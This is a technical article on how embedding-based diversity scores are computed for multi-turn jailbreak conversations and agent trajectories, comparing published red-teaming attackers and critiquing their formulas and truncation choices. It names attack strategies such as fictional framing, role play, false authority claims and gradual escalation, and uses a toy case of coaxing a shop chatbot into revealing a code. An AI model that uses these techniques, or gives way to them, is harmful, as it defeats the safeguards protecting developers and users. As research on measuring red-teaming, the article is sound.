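# Embedding multi-turn conversations and agent trajectories for diversity measurement

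## Conversations, trajectories and diversity scores

A diversity score measures how varied a set of texts is. Researchers use these scores to compare training corpora, to check whether a language model keeps giving the same answer in different words, and, in AI safety, to assess red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its failures. Many current scores start from embeddings. An encoder, a trained neural network, assigns each text a vector (its embedding), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. It is much less clear what to give the encoder for a conversation of ten messages, or for the run of an AI agent that searched files, called a payment system and read the results, than for a single sentence, and different choices give different scores.

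### Why red-teamers measure diversity

Much red-teaming is now automated. One language model, the attacker, writes messages meant to make another model, the target, do something its developers forbid, and a classifier or a third model judges the reply. The main metric is the attack success rate, which is the share of the attacker's goals for which the target complies. An attacker that finds one framing that works can reuse it for every goal and score very well, even though a thousand such successes amount to little more than the same test repeated.

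Reinforcement learning pushes attackers in this direction because it strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) rewarded three attackers only for success and trained each against a defender that was also being trained. The attackers' first attempts worked for at most 4% of the goals in a separate test panel before training, and for 58% to 85% afterwards. The spread in embedding space among attacks written for the same goal fell by 37% to 39%. Stories and hypotheticals rose from 14% of successes early in training to 63% late in training.

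A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause of the narrowing. It happened even against a defender that never changed, and attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled an earlier failure. Both findings suggest that the success-only reward caused the narrowing, but they don't prove it because each condition was run only once. By the end of the main run, 83% to 88% of the attacks opened with the same four words.

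An attacker that narrows like this causes two problems. First, a defender trained against it sees only a few kinds of attack. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, saw the same collapse, found that two recent remedies did not stop it, and suspected that it leaves their defenders weaker against unfamiliar attacks. Second, a narrow attacker can miss a model's weaknesses, because different models are vulnerable to different attacks. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, sorted successful attacks on several commercial models by technique. Requests framed as fiction succeeded most often against GPT-5-mini, while requests for instructions one step at a time succeeded most often against Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker that used only fiction would therefore make Claude Opus 4.6 look safer than it is.

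It is less clear how much deliberate variety an attacker needs. The attacker in *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) draws up a different persona and plan for each attempt. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared X-Teaming's way of generating messages with one that keeps a single strategy and relies on random sampling for variation. After enough runs, the two succeeded about equally often, but equal success rates don't show whether they exposed the same weaknesses. The result also suggests that variety can lie in the course a conversation takes, which a count of named techniques would miss.

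Some developers include diversity in the reward, as in *CoFiBreak* and *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). The latter gives an attack a higher reward if its average cosine similarity to a set of reference attacks is low. In one of its configurations, this slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of goals and raised it on unfamiliar ones; in another, training collapsed for no clear reason. A score's gaps matter more when it is used as a reward, because training will ignore whatever the score doesn't measure. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that spread between embeddings does not guarantee variety in attack style or in the kind of harm targeted.

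### Turns, trajectories and escalation paths

A turn is one message in a conversation, from the user (or attacker) or the model. Usage varies, though. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count a prompt and its reply as one turn, so a ten-turn conversation by their count has twenty messages.

A trajectory is the full ordered record of one run. It consists of the turns in a dialogue, or the actions and resulting observations of an agent (a model that acts through software tools). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms for the complete record of one attempt at a task, including tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. It distinguishes this record from the outcome. For example, an agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

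A trajectory depends on the target as well as the attacker. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' set-up, the attacker reads each reply before writing its next message, so the same attacker can produce quite different trajectories with different targets. Other systems write all the attacker's messages in advance and send them one by one.

Three further terms describe what happens inside an attack:

- The intent is the goal that an attacker pursues, whatever the way it is pursued.
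- The strategy is the technique. Tava distinguishes seven families, among them fictional or hypothetical framing, role play, claims of authority, and asking for the same content in another format.
- The escalation path is the order and pace in which a conversation moves from harmless turns towards the intent.

The last two are worth keeping separate, though they are easy to confuse and Zhang and colleagues count a gradual path from background questions to a specific request as part of the strategy. Two attackers may both use a fictional framing, one in the opening message and the other after five friendly exchanges. A list of techniques would put both attacks in the same category, but they test the target differently. In the second attack, each message may look innocent, and only the accumulated context reveals the intent.

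### From vectors to a score

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$d(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Some papers halve it so that it runs from 0 to 1, so published numbers are directly comparable only when they use the same scale.

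Mean pairwise distance is the average of these distances over all pairs in a set. For n items with embeddings e₁ to eₙ,

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(e_i, e_j)$$

The fraction in front is one over the number of pairs. In the main run of Tava's follow-up study, the mean distance between attacks on the same goal fell from 0.211 to 0.109. Such values are hard to interpret alone because their scale depends on the encoder and the texts, including how long the texts are. Among the attacks that Tava collected before training, the average distance was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. A set's measured diversity can therefore fall partly because its texts grew longer.

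Mean pairwise distance is the most common embedding-based score, but there is a good case against it. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) built series of datasets whose order of diversity they knew in advance, then checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. Each series varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, or how different the topics were. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated vectors. On sentences from Wikipedia, its average correlation with the true order dropped to roughly half, several other measures beat it, and the researchers advise against using it.

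Part of the score's weakness is that each doubling of variety raises it by less than the one before. If a large set divides evenly into kinds of text at distance 1 from one another, it scores about 0.5 with two kinds, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposes a measure of the effective number of distinct items, which runs from 1, when all n items are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. To compute it, the user chooses a similarity function, divides the n × n matrix of similarities by n, and takes the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues.

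### The representation and the formula

Every diversity score of this kind combines a representation with a formula. The representation turns each trajectory into something that can be compared with others, such as a vector, a sequence of vectors, a graph, or a set of labels. The formula, such as mean pairwise distance or the Vendi score, turns the represented items into a number. Either formula can be used with any of these representations, but no formula can recover information that the representation discards, such as the order of the turns.

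Tava's follow-up study measured the diversity of attacks from the same training runs in two ways. One was the average embedding distance between pairs of attacks. The other was the average distance between pairs when each attack is represented as a set of three-word sequences, so that two attacks are far apart if they share few sequences. In the main run, the embedding distance fell by about half, while the word-sequence distance stayed within 4% of its starting value throughout. The word-sequence distance did not reflect this narrowing because attacks on the same goal shared few three-word sequences to begin with.

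The diversity score also depends on which text is embedded. Rahman and colleagues used one encoder throughout and got a diversity of 0.702 for their system's attack plans and 0.466 for the messages the attacker actually sent. Their lead over an earlier system, ActorAttack, shrank from 153% on plans to 62% on messages. The comparison is imperfect because they sampled ten plans per goal but only three successful messages. Still, a reader who saw only the plan scores would overestimate how varied the attacks were.

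Changing the embeddings can even reverse rankings. On one benchmark, Song and colleagues scored an older attacker, Jailbreak-R1, at 0.406 and their own at 0.372 with unmodified embeddings. When they removed information about intent from the embeddings and kept the same prompts and averaging, their own attacker scored 0.363 and Jailbreak-R1 scored 0.193.

We have much less evidence about representations than about formulas. Su and colleagues compared 21 measures but only a handful of encoders, though the choice of encoder still mattered. One trained to recognise writing style could not track topic variety at all, and mean pairwise distance performed weakly with one meaning-based encoder and reasonably well with another. They tested single sentences but not paragraphs or documents, and conversations are further still from what they tested. One can embed a whole transcript at once, but any text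 beyond the encoder's length limit may be truncated. One can also embed each turn separately, then either pool the vectors into one or align two conversations step by step.

### Four conversations with a shop's chatbot

To illustrate these choices, suppose that users try to talk a shop's chatbot into revealing an unreleased discount code. Their intent is always the same, but their turns come in four kinds: small talk (a), a fictional framing (b), a direct request for the code (c) and a claim to be a member of staff (d). Each kind has its own vector of length 1, and the four vectors are mutually perpendicular, so two turns of the same kind are at cosine distance 0 and two turns of different kinds are at distance 1. Real encoders don't produce such clear-cut distances, as the distances of about 0.2 between attacks on one goal show, but these simplified vectors make it possible to follow every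 step by hand.

Four dialogues are enough. Leaving out the chatbot's replies, they run as follows:

- P = (a, b, c): small talk, then the fictional framing, then the direct request.
- Q = (c, b, a): the direct request first, then the fictional framing, then small talk.
- R = (a, a, b, c): the same as P, with one more turn of small talk at the start.
- T = (a, b, d): the same opening as P, but with a claim to be staff in place of the direct request.

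Most people who read these dialogues would say that P and R take the same path, because the user in R chats a little longer and then does exactly what the user in P does. P and Q contain the same three kinds of turn but take different paths. The user in P works up to the request, while the user in Q opens with it and then backs away, which is hardly escalation. P and T also take different paths, although they are indistinguishable until the last turn, where one user asks for the code outright and the other pretends to have a right to it. A chatbot might well refuse the direct request but accept the false claim.

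These are judgements, and someone who studies how long attackers are willing to wait could reasonably object that R's slower start is the interesting part. But for a red-teamer who wants to know how many different approaches a set of attacks includes, the extra turn of small talk adds almost nothing. A representation suited to that purpose should place R close to P, and Q and T clearly further away.

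## Which text is embedded and which conversations are compared

Several published diversity scores for multi-turn attackers follow the definition in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*. In that paper, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced ActorAttack (ActorBreaker in the current version), an attacker that finds people, books or organisations connected with a harmful goal and builds a conversation around one of them. They ran it three times on each goal, embedded the attacker's messages, and took the mean pairwise distance between runs. Against four target models, ActorAttack scored 0.32 to 0.36. Crescendo, an older attacker that escalates gradually by building on the target's replies, scored 0.22 to 0.25. Chain of Attack, which steers its messages by their semantic relevance to the goal, scored 0.16 to 0.21.

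Other researchers have since used ActorAttack as a baseline for their own attackers, with the same type of encoder and nearly the same formula, but they report different diversity scores for it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target, Ren and colleagues measured 0.36 for ActorAttack, while *NEXUS* (Rafiei Asl, Narula and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.30. The NEXUS attacker, which expands a goal into a network of topics and question sequences and tests these in simulation first, scored 0.38. It therefore leads by 0.08 using the ActorAttack score in *NEXUS*, but by only 0.02 using Ren and colleagues' score. The two teams embedded different text and compared different sets of conversations.

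### Plans, messages and whole dialogues

Ren and colleagues compare single messages. Their definition covers the attacker's prompts "in one turn" across runs, so each message is compared only with messages from the same turn in other runs. They do not state which turn the published scores come from, or whether they averaged over turns, and this could matter a good deal. In the shop example, the distance between P and T is 0 for their opening messages and 1 for their last. Ren and colleagues also print the openings of three Crescendo conversations about one goal, which are very similar. A score based on first turns might therefore show less diversity for Crescendo than a score based on later turns.

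X-Teaming writes a plan before the attacker sends anything. Each plan contains a persona, a context, an approach and a turn-by-turn outline of the conversation. Rahman and colleagues report a plan score of 0.702, which covers the personas, contexts and approaches. ActorAttack has no such plans, so they compared its pairs of an actor and that actor's relationship to the goal, which scored 0.278.

It is hard to learn much from that gap, because a persona, a context and an approach can all vary freely, while an actor's relationship to the goal has to stay close to the goal. X-Teaming's planner also works in batches of ten, is given the previous batch before writing the next, and is instructed to make the plans different. The comparison also leaves out the turn-by-turn outline, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in escalation paths because the outline is the part of the plan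 that describes the path. Two plans with identical outlines would therefore count as diverse if their personas differed, and the comparison would miss different outlines in plans that share a persona, context and approach.

For the messages the attackers actually sent, X-Teaming scores 0.466 and ActorAttack scores 0.288. This comparison is much fairer because both attackers contribute the same kind of text, but it is small. Three successful queries for each of 40 random goals make only 120 pairs in all, whereas ten plans make 45 pairs for every goal. Scores also vary between goals. For the one goal whose plans the paper compares pair by pair, the average was 0.82, well above the overall 0.702.

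The word "query" is also ambiguous, since it could mean one message or everything the attacker wrote in a conversation. If it means one message, two queries may differ only because one comes early in a conversation and the other late.

The largest unit is the whole dialogue. *PLAGUE* (2025), which describes an attacker with interchangeable planning and execution modules, embeds the full dialogue, including the target's replies. Rafiei Asl and colleagues also write of full-dialogue embeddings, but define the items as "concatenated multi-turn prompts", which would normally mean the attacker's side only. A whole dialogue contains the escalation path, though one vector may not preserve it. It is also much longer than a single message, and Tava found that longer attacks lie closer together, so whole dialogues may score lower on diversity than single messages even when the attacks are equally varied.

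### The target's half of the conversation

The target's replies can easily make up most of a conversation's text. In a sample conversation from *PLAGUE*, the attacker writes one sentence per turn and the target answers each with a long, structured document.

A rough model shows how including the chatbot's replies can lower a diversity score. Suppose two users of the shop's chatbot take completely different approaches, so the embeddings of their own messages are at distance 1, but the chatbot gives both the same replies. Suppose also that a dialogue's embedding is the sum of a vector for the user's side and a perpendicular vector for the chatbot's side. If the two sides have equal weight, the dialogues are at distance 0.5. If the chatbot's side has three times the weight, the distance is 0.1. Real encoders don't combine texts this simply, but shared replies plausibly reduce distances there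 too, especially between successful attacks on a single goal, since these all end with the target supplying much the same content.

Replies can also add variety that the attacker didn't create. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, trained attackers that write all their messages in advance, without seeing any replies. They ran their target models at temperature 1, so a model could answer the same message differently each time. If such an attacker sent the same five messages twice, a diversity score based on its messages would be 0, but one based on the full dialogues would probably be higher. Ren and colleagues set the target's temperature to 0, which removes most of this variation.

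Embedding only the attacker's turns is better for measuring how varied a red-team attacker is. The target's replies should be included when measuring how many different ways the target fails.

### Successful attacks or all attempts

A good reason to leave out failed attempts is that an attacker can produce very varied conversations, and so raise its diversity score, by losing track of its goal. Feng and colleagues call this problem intent drift. They tested ActorAttack against GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, on the goals in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The target's final reply contained no refusal for 88.3% of the goals, but a language model judge found that only 6.5% of the replies fulfilled the request. One conversation meant to produce a tutorial on identity theft ended with a harmless question about modern security practices.

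Ren and colleagues don't mention restricting their diversity scores to successful attacks. Drift may have mattered less in their experiments, where ActorAttack succeeded on 78% of goals on average, but that success rate also depends on the judge.

If only successful attacks are compared, the diversity score depends on the judge that classifies them as successful. When Feng and colleagues ran Crescendo against GPT-oss-20B on the same goals, the success rate was 21.2% under one judge and 40.2% under another. Using the second judge would include nearly twice as many conversations from the same attacker in the diversity score.

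A filter also changes which goals count. *PLAGUE* made three attempts at each goal and computed diversity only for goals with at least two successes. If every goal were equally difficult, an attacker that succeeds in 30% of its attempts would have two or more successes on about 22% of the goals, compared with about 97% for an attacker that succeeds in 90%. But some goals are easier than others, so a weak attacker's score mostly describes how it behaves on the easy ones.

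This affects the paper's main comparison. *PLAGUE* reports that ActorAttack is more diverse than the new attacker, but ActorAttack succeeded much less often. Against OpenAI's o3, for instance, it succeeded on 32% of goals, compared with 66% for the new attacker. The two diversity scores therefore cover different goals, and nobody knows whether easy goals leave more or less room for variety. Another result is easier to trust. When the new attacker used ActorAttack's planning module, its diversity rose by 15% and its success rate hardly changed, so the two versions probably succeeded on similar numbers of goals.

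### Which pairs enter the average

Ren and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues and *PLAGUE* compare only attacks that share a goal. Rafiei Asl and colleagues do not state whether they do. Without this restriction, most pairs would have different goals. Rahman and colleagues, for example, have three queries for each of 40 goals. Comparing all 120 queries with one another would give 7,140 pairs, of which only 120, or 1.7%, share a goal. The average would then almost entirely reflect how much the goals differ, and an attacker that put every goal into the same template could score well.

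A similar problem arises when researchers pool several attackers. Feng and colleagues trained attackers from several base models against more than one training target, and they report that tactics differ between training runs and starting points. In one sample conversation, an attacker built on a 7-billion-parameter model moves from general background questions towards the goal. In another, an attacker built on a 14-billion-parameter model uses the pretext of writing a novel. These examples show that training can produce different tactics, but not that either attacker has more than one.

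The difference between pooled and per-attacker diversity can be extreme. If ten attackers each repeat a single approach, and the ten approaches are all at distance 1 from one another, each attacker has a diversity of 0. Ten conversations from each attacker give 4,950 pairs, of which 4,500 are between different attackers, so the pooled score is 0.91. That score fairly describes what a red team gets if it runs all ten attackers, but not what it gets from any one of them.

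### Checking the formulas

Two of the printed formulas have problems. With φ(x) for the embedding of a text x and n for the number of texts, Ren and colleagues' definition reads

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i>j} \frac{\phi(x_i) \cdot \phi(x_j)}{\lVert \phi(x_i) \rVert^2 \, \lVert \phi(x_j) \rVert^2}$$

*PLAGUE* gives the same formula, which divides by the squares of the vectors' lengths, whereas cosine similarity divides by the lengths themselves. The results are the same if every vector has length 1, as with many sentence encoders. But if the vectors have length 2, two identical messages get a similarity of 4/16, or 0.25, and so a diversity of 0.75 instead of 0. The exponent is most likely a misprint for the subscript 2 that marks Euclidean length.

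The formula in *NEXUS* has the correct lengths but a different divisor:

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i>j} \frac{\phi(x_i) \cdot \phi(x_j)}{\lVert \phi(x_i) \rVert \, \lVert \phi(x_j) \rVert}$$

The formula sums over n(n − 1)/2 pairs but divides by n², which is more than twice the number of pairs. If all the dialogues are identical, every cosine is 1 and the score is (n + 1)/(2n), which is 0.75 for two dialogues and 0.55 for ten. Even the most repetitive set of dialogues therefore scores above 0.5.

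Rafiei Asl and colleagues report scores between 0.27 and 0.38, so they cannot have used the formula as printed. They may have averaged over pairs, which would make their scores ordinary mean pairwise distances. Or they may have summed over every combination of i and j, including each dialogue with itself. That would explain the division by n² and make each score (n − 1)/n times the mean pairwise distance. A score of 0.30 would then mean an average distance of 0.45 in a set of three dialogues but 0.33 in a set of ten. The factor (n − 1)/n would also favour attackers that succeed often, because only successful dialogues enter the set, and the NEXUS attacker has the highest success rates in the paper. Anyone who wants to reuse these scores should check the released code first.

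### Which scores can stand side by side

All the measurements in the table use an encoder that their authors call MiniLMv2. MiniLMv2 is a method for compressing larger models, and it has produced more than one encoder, so even here the match may not be exact.

| Measurement | Text | Conversations compared | Formula | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Attacker's messages in one turn | Three runs per goal, no success filter mentioned | Mean over pairs, with squared lengths | ActorAttack 0.32–0.36; Crescendo 0.22–0.25; Chain of Attack 0.16–0.21 |
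| Rahman and colleagues, plans | Persona, context and approach for X-Teaming; actor and relationship for ActorAttack | Ten plans per goal | Based on cosine similarity, described in words | X-Teaming 0.702; ActorAttack 0.278 |
| Rahman and colleagues, queries | Attacker's queries | Three successful queries for each of 40 goals | Based on cosine similarity, described in words | X-Teaming 0.466; ActorAttack 0.288 |
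| Rafiei Asl and colleagues | Full dialogues, or possibly the attacker's side only | Successful attacks; shared goal not stated | Sum over pairs divided by n², which cannot give the reported scores | NEXUS 0.28–0.38; ActorAttack 0.27 and 0.30 |
| *PLAGUE* | Full dialogues with replies | Goals with at least two successes in three runs | As in Ren and colleagues | ActorAttack above the new attacker |

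Two comparisons are reasonably sound. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, ActorAttack scored higher than Crescendo and Chain of Attack against all four targets, and the scoring procedure was the same each time. Rahman and colleagues' query scores support the claim that X-Teaming sends more varied messages than ActorAttack, at least among successful attacks on those 40 goals. Their plan scores do not support a similar claim about planning because the texts being compared are of different kinds.

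The rankings in *NEXUS* and *PLAGUE* are weaker evidence because, although each paper applied the same procedure to all its attackers, the success filter left a different set of conversations for each attacker. The doubt about the formula further weakens the evidence for the NEXUS attacker's ranking.

Scores from different papers should not be compared, because they may be computed on different text. X-Teaming's 0.466 comes from attacker queries, while the NEXUS attacker's 0.28 to 0.38 seems to come from whole dialogues, so the gap doesn't show that X-Teaming is more diverse. Measuring both against ActorAttack doesn't solve the problem. X-Teaming's query score is 62% higher than ActorAttack's, and the NEXUS attacker's score is 30% higher with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the target, but changing the embedded text can affect two attackers very differently. Embedding queries instead of plans cut X-Teaming's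 score by a third and left ActorAttack's almost unchanged.

A proper comparison would run one procedure over both attackers' conversations on the same goals. Public data could supply some of these conversations, since ActorAttack (Ren et al.) and X-Teaming (Rahman et al.) both have released datasets for safety training. However, the X-Teaming dataset replaces the harmful replies with refusals, and the ActorAttack dataset inserts refusals at the point where the target first gave way. Only the attackers' turns in these datasets would be usable.

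## Embedding the whole transcript and what truncation removes

The simplest way to represent a conversation is to treat it as one long text. A program joins the turns in order, usually with a speaker label before each, and splits the result into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. If there are more tokens than the encoder accepts, the program drops the excess, normally from the end. The encoder then turns the rest into a single vector.

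Joining the turns into one text can affect the score. Speaker labels identify who wrote each turn, but they recur in every transcript, so they make the embeddings of short transcripts slightly more similar. A shared system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can distort the score more. If every transcript from the shop's chatbot starts with the same 400 tokens of instructions, an encoder with a 512-token limit has room for only 112 tokens of conversation. Common embedding libraries cut off the rest without raising an error, so the loss is easy to overlook.

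### How much of a conversation fits

Encoders differ in how much text they accept. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 accepts 256 tokens by default, and many other small encoders accept at most 512. Nomic Embed v1.5 accepts 8,192, and the Qwen3 embedding models accept about 32,000.

Multi-turn attacks are long by the standards of the small encoders. Rahman and colleagues report that, across eight targets, the average length of X-Teaming's successful attacks ranges from 1,647 tokens for a version of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training to 5,330 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. An agent that reads files and logs can produce a transcript of 100,000 or even 500,000 tokens. The table shows how much of each transcript different windows would cover. The shares are approximate because token counts depend on the tokeniser.

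| Transcript | Tokens | 256-token window | 512-token window | 8,192-token window | 32,768-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming against Llama 3 8B with safety training | 1,647 | 16% | 31% | all | all |
| X-Teaming against GPT-4o | 2,649 | 10% | 19% | all | all |
| X-Teaming against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5,330 | 5% | 10% | all | all |
| Agent run, shorter example | 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 8% | 33% |
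| Agent run, longer example | 500,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 7% |

X-Teaming's successful attacks took about four exchanges, each consisting of a message and its reply. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, an exchange averaged about 1,330 tokens. If the exchanges were roughly equal in length, a 512-token window would end partway through the first reply. A diversity score based on that window would measure variation in the attacker's opening messages and part of the target's first replies, but would not capture the escalation in later exchanges. Even an 8,192-token window may sometimes be too short, because a conversation of seven exchanges, the usual maximum in these experiments, would come to about 9,300 tokens at the same rate.

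A fixed window also covers a smaller share of the conversation when the target model writes longer replies. If an attacker sent the same messages to a terse model and a talkative one, the window would include more of the attacker's messages to the terse model. The attacker could then seem more varied against one target only because the replies differed in length.

Rahman and colleagues' own diversity scores probably avoid this problem because they come from plans and attacker queries, which are much shorter than whole conversations. The risk is greater when researchers embed full dialogues with a small encoder, as in *NEXUS* and *PLAGUE*. *NEXUS* doesn't mention a token limit in its score definition or implementation details, so it is unclear whether the encoder received complete dialogues. Rafiei Asl and colleagues may have split long dialogues or, as their definition of the items suggests,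 embedded only the attacker's side. The attacker's side would probably fit into 256 tokens, since a NEXUS attack has at most five queries and the printed examples are only a sentence or two long. Five exchanges with full replies would probably exceed 512 tokens.

### A two-turn window in the shop example

Suppose an encoder has room for only two of the users' turns in the shop dialogues. Truncation then reduces both P and T to (a, b), the small talk followed by the fictional framing. P and T differ only in the last turn, which is removed, so any encoder gives the truncated dialogues a distance of 0.

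Truncation shortens R to (a, a) and Q to (c, b). If the encoder adds up the turn vectors, R is at distance 0.29 from P, and Q is at distance 0.5. R is then further from P than T is, even though R takes the same path as P and T takes a different one. The extra turn of small talk in R has pushed the fictional framing out of the window.

Truncation can raise or lower the diversity score of a real set of attacks. It lowers the score when an attacker's conversations begin alike and diverge later, but can raise it when the attacker adopts a new persona in every opening message and always makes the same final request.

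### Why a longer window is not enough

An encoder that accepts the whole transcript may still give the later parts less influence on the vector. Researchers have studied this position bias mainly in search engines, where it makes documents hard to find if the relevant passage comes late.

*Dwell in the Beginning* (Coelho, Martins and colleagues, 2024) trained an encoder with a 2,048-token window to match search queries with web documents. For 1,130 queries, the paper moved the relevant passage to each of ten positions in its document. Search results improved when the passage came first and got worse when it came anywhere else. The paper also cut 24,000 documents into ten equal slices and compared each slice's embedding with the whole document's. The similarity tended to fall from the first slice to the last.

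They tested the encoder after each stage of training and found that the bias appeared during contrastive pre-training, when an encoder learns to give similar vectors to two excerpts from the same document and dissimilar vectors to excerpts from different documents. They suspect the bias comes from the documents, because web pages often put their main points first. The excerpts were taken from random positions, so the procedure did not favour openings. Further training on search queries strengthened the bias. In half of a large sample of the documents used in that training, the relevant passage began within the first 746 characters.

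Escalating attacks tend to open with their least revealing turns, so an encoder that has learned to favour openings will favour those turns.

Newer encoders show a similar pattern. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) compares the embeddings of whole passages with those of their beginnings, middles and ends. On 10,000 passages from SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset, the average similarity to the full passage with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. These passages averaged only 146 words, so truncation cannot explain the difference. On 10,000 longer passages from educational web pages, the beginning was again the most similar, at 0.90, compared with 0.74 for the middle and 0.78 for the end.

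These similarities don't prove that the encoder is biased, because the opening of a passage often introduces its topic and might resemble the whole even if the encoder gave every word equal influence. Researchers have to reorder the text to separate the encoder's behaviour from the way people write.

*Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) shuffled the sentences of documents before embedding them, then expressed each document's vector as a weighted sum of its sentences' vectors. Sentences that landed near the start tended to get higher weights. The effect was consistent but weak, with correlations between position and weight of −0.08 to −0.13, so position explained less than 2% of the variation in the weights.

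Adding irrelevant text had a larger effect, which depended on how the encoder represents word order. Lee and colleagues inserted placeholder text equal to 20% of a document. In a group of encoders that includes Nomic Embed v1.5, the average similarity to the original was 0.82 after an insertion at the start and 0.97 after one at the end. In another group, which uses a method called ALiBi, it was at least 0.98 in both cases. The first group's result is another reason to remove a shared system prompt, because the prompt comes at the start, where extra text changes the vector most.

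Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment for long conversations in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens each and embedded every set in every possible order, so each article appeared equally often in each position. Both encoders, mGTE and jina-v3, accept 8,192 tokens, and every joined document stayed within that limit.

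For documents made of three English articles, the jina-v3 embedding of the whole document had an average similarity of 0.79 to the first article, 0.51 to the second and 0.46 to the third. The corresponding figures for mGTE were 0.75, 0.70 and 0.64. mGTE's bias toward the first article was much stronger in German, where the similarity was 0.94 to the first article and 0.43 to each of the other two. Language can therefore matter as much as the encoder, which complicates comparing attacks in different languages.

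A conversation is probably an easier case, because its turns usually share a topic while these articles did not. Some results also rest on few texts. The 1,080 five-article documents in each language came from only nine sets of articles, each arranged in all 120 possible orders.

The shop example shows how such a bias could affect a diversity score. Suppose the encoder accepts all three turns of P and T but weights their vectors 3, 2 and 1, in order, before adding them up. P and T differ only in their last turn, so their distance is 1/14, or 0.07. If they differed only in their first turn, it would be 9/14, or 0.64. With equal weights, it would be 0.33 in both cases. These weights are invented for easy arithmetic, but any encoder that gives earlier turns more weight will shrink late differences in the same way.

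A better encoder can reduce the problem. In *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*, voyage-3-large's similarity to the full text on the SQuAD passages fell only from 0.87 for the beginning to 0.83 for the end. Search performance is a poor guide to choosing an encoder, though. NV-Embed-v2 was about as good at finding answers at the end of the educational web passages as at the beginning, yet its similarity to the full text fell from 0.84 for the beginning to 0.77 for the end. This drop matters more here than the search result because diversity scores depend on similarities between embeddings.

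### Correcting the bias inside the encoder

Schuhmacher and colleagues also found a likely mechanism in the encoder mGTE and a way to counteract it. The encoder takes a document's vector from a special token at the start of the text. That token gathers information from the other tokens, and attention weights determine how much each one contributes. On average, the first 128 tokens received more attention than any later block of the same size.

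The fix, attention calibration, divides the text into blocks of, say, 128 tokens. In the top six of the network's twelve layers, it gives every block the same total attention and keeps the relative weights within each block. This requires two passes through the encoder but no retraining. For documents made of three English articles, the similarities changed from 0.75, 0.70 and 0.64 to 0.70, 0.72 and 0.70. For German, they changed from 0.94, 0.43 and 0.43 to 0.68, 0.60 and 0.59, which is still uneven but much less so.

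The evidence for the fix is promising but narrow. The researchers tested it mainly on mGTE and did not measure whether it improves results in an application. Encoders such as jina-v3, which average the vectors of all tokens, would need a different version. The fix can also overcorrect when languages are mixed. In documents with a German article followed by two English ones, the calibrated similarities were 0.62, 0.73 and 0.71, so the first article now had the least influence.

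A further problem for conversations is that calibration balances blocks of text rather than turns. A 1,000-token reply fills almost eight blocks, while a 40-token message from an attacker fills less than a third of one. Using one block per turn might suit conversations better, but the researchers used only fixed-size blocks.

### Short messages among long replies

Even without position bias, long replies would have most of the influence on a whole-transcript embedding. In an encoder that averages token vectors, each turn's share of the average equals its share of the tokens. X-Teaming's conversations with GPT-4o average 2,649 tokens. If an attacker sends four 40-token messages in a conversation of that length, it writes 160 of the tokens, or 6%. Its influence may be greater than 6%, because each token's vector also reflects the surrounding text and the replies respond to the attacker's messages.

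Lee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that long replies dominate a transcript's embedding. Across eight encoders and five collections of text, a weighted sum of sentence vectors explained 88% of the variance in a document's vector on average. This figure probably overstates how well the approximation works, because they fitted a separate weight for every sentence and measured the fit on the same data. They also tested documents, not conversations. Still, if a transcript's embedding is roughly a weighted sum of its sentence vectors, one sentence from the attacker will usually affect it much less than a thirty-sentence reply.

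A small window makes the imbalance worse. In the GPT-4o example, each reply averages about 620 tokens, so a 512-token window would typically cover the attacker's first message and most of the first reply. It would miss the other three messages, including the one that finally gets the target to comply. Position bias might give the first message some extra weight, but that helps little if the message is small talk.

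### Splitting the transcript into chunks

Chunking divides a transcript into pieces that fit into the window and embeds each piece separately. A conversation of 5,330 tokens becomes eleven chunks of up to 512 tokens, and an agent run of 100,000 tokens becomes thirteen chunks of up to 8,192. This keeps all the text and limits position bias to within each chunk, but it produces several vectors per transcript, which researchers have to pool or align. Chunking alone does not give the attacker's messages more weight, because most chunks will still consist largely of replies.

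The position of the cuts also matters. Lee and colleagues note that chunking adds noise at the beginnings and ends of documents. In a conversation, cuts at fixed intervals can split a message or group it with the end of an unrelated reply. Cutting between turns avoids this, but the chunks vary in length and a very long reply may still need splitting.

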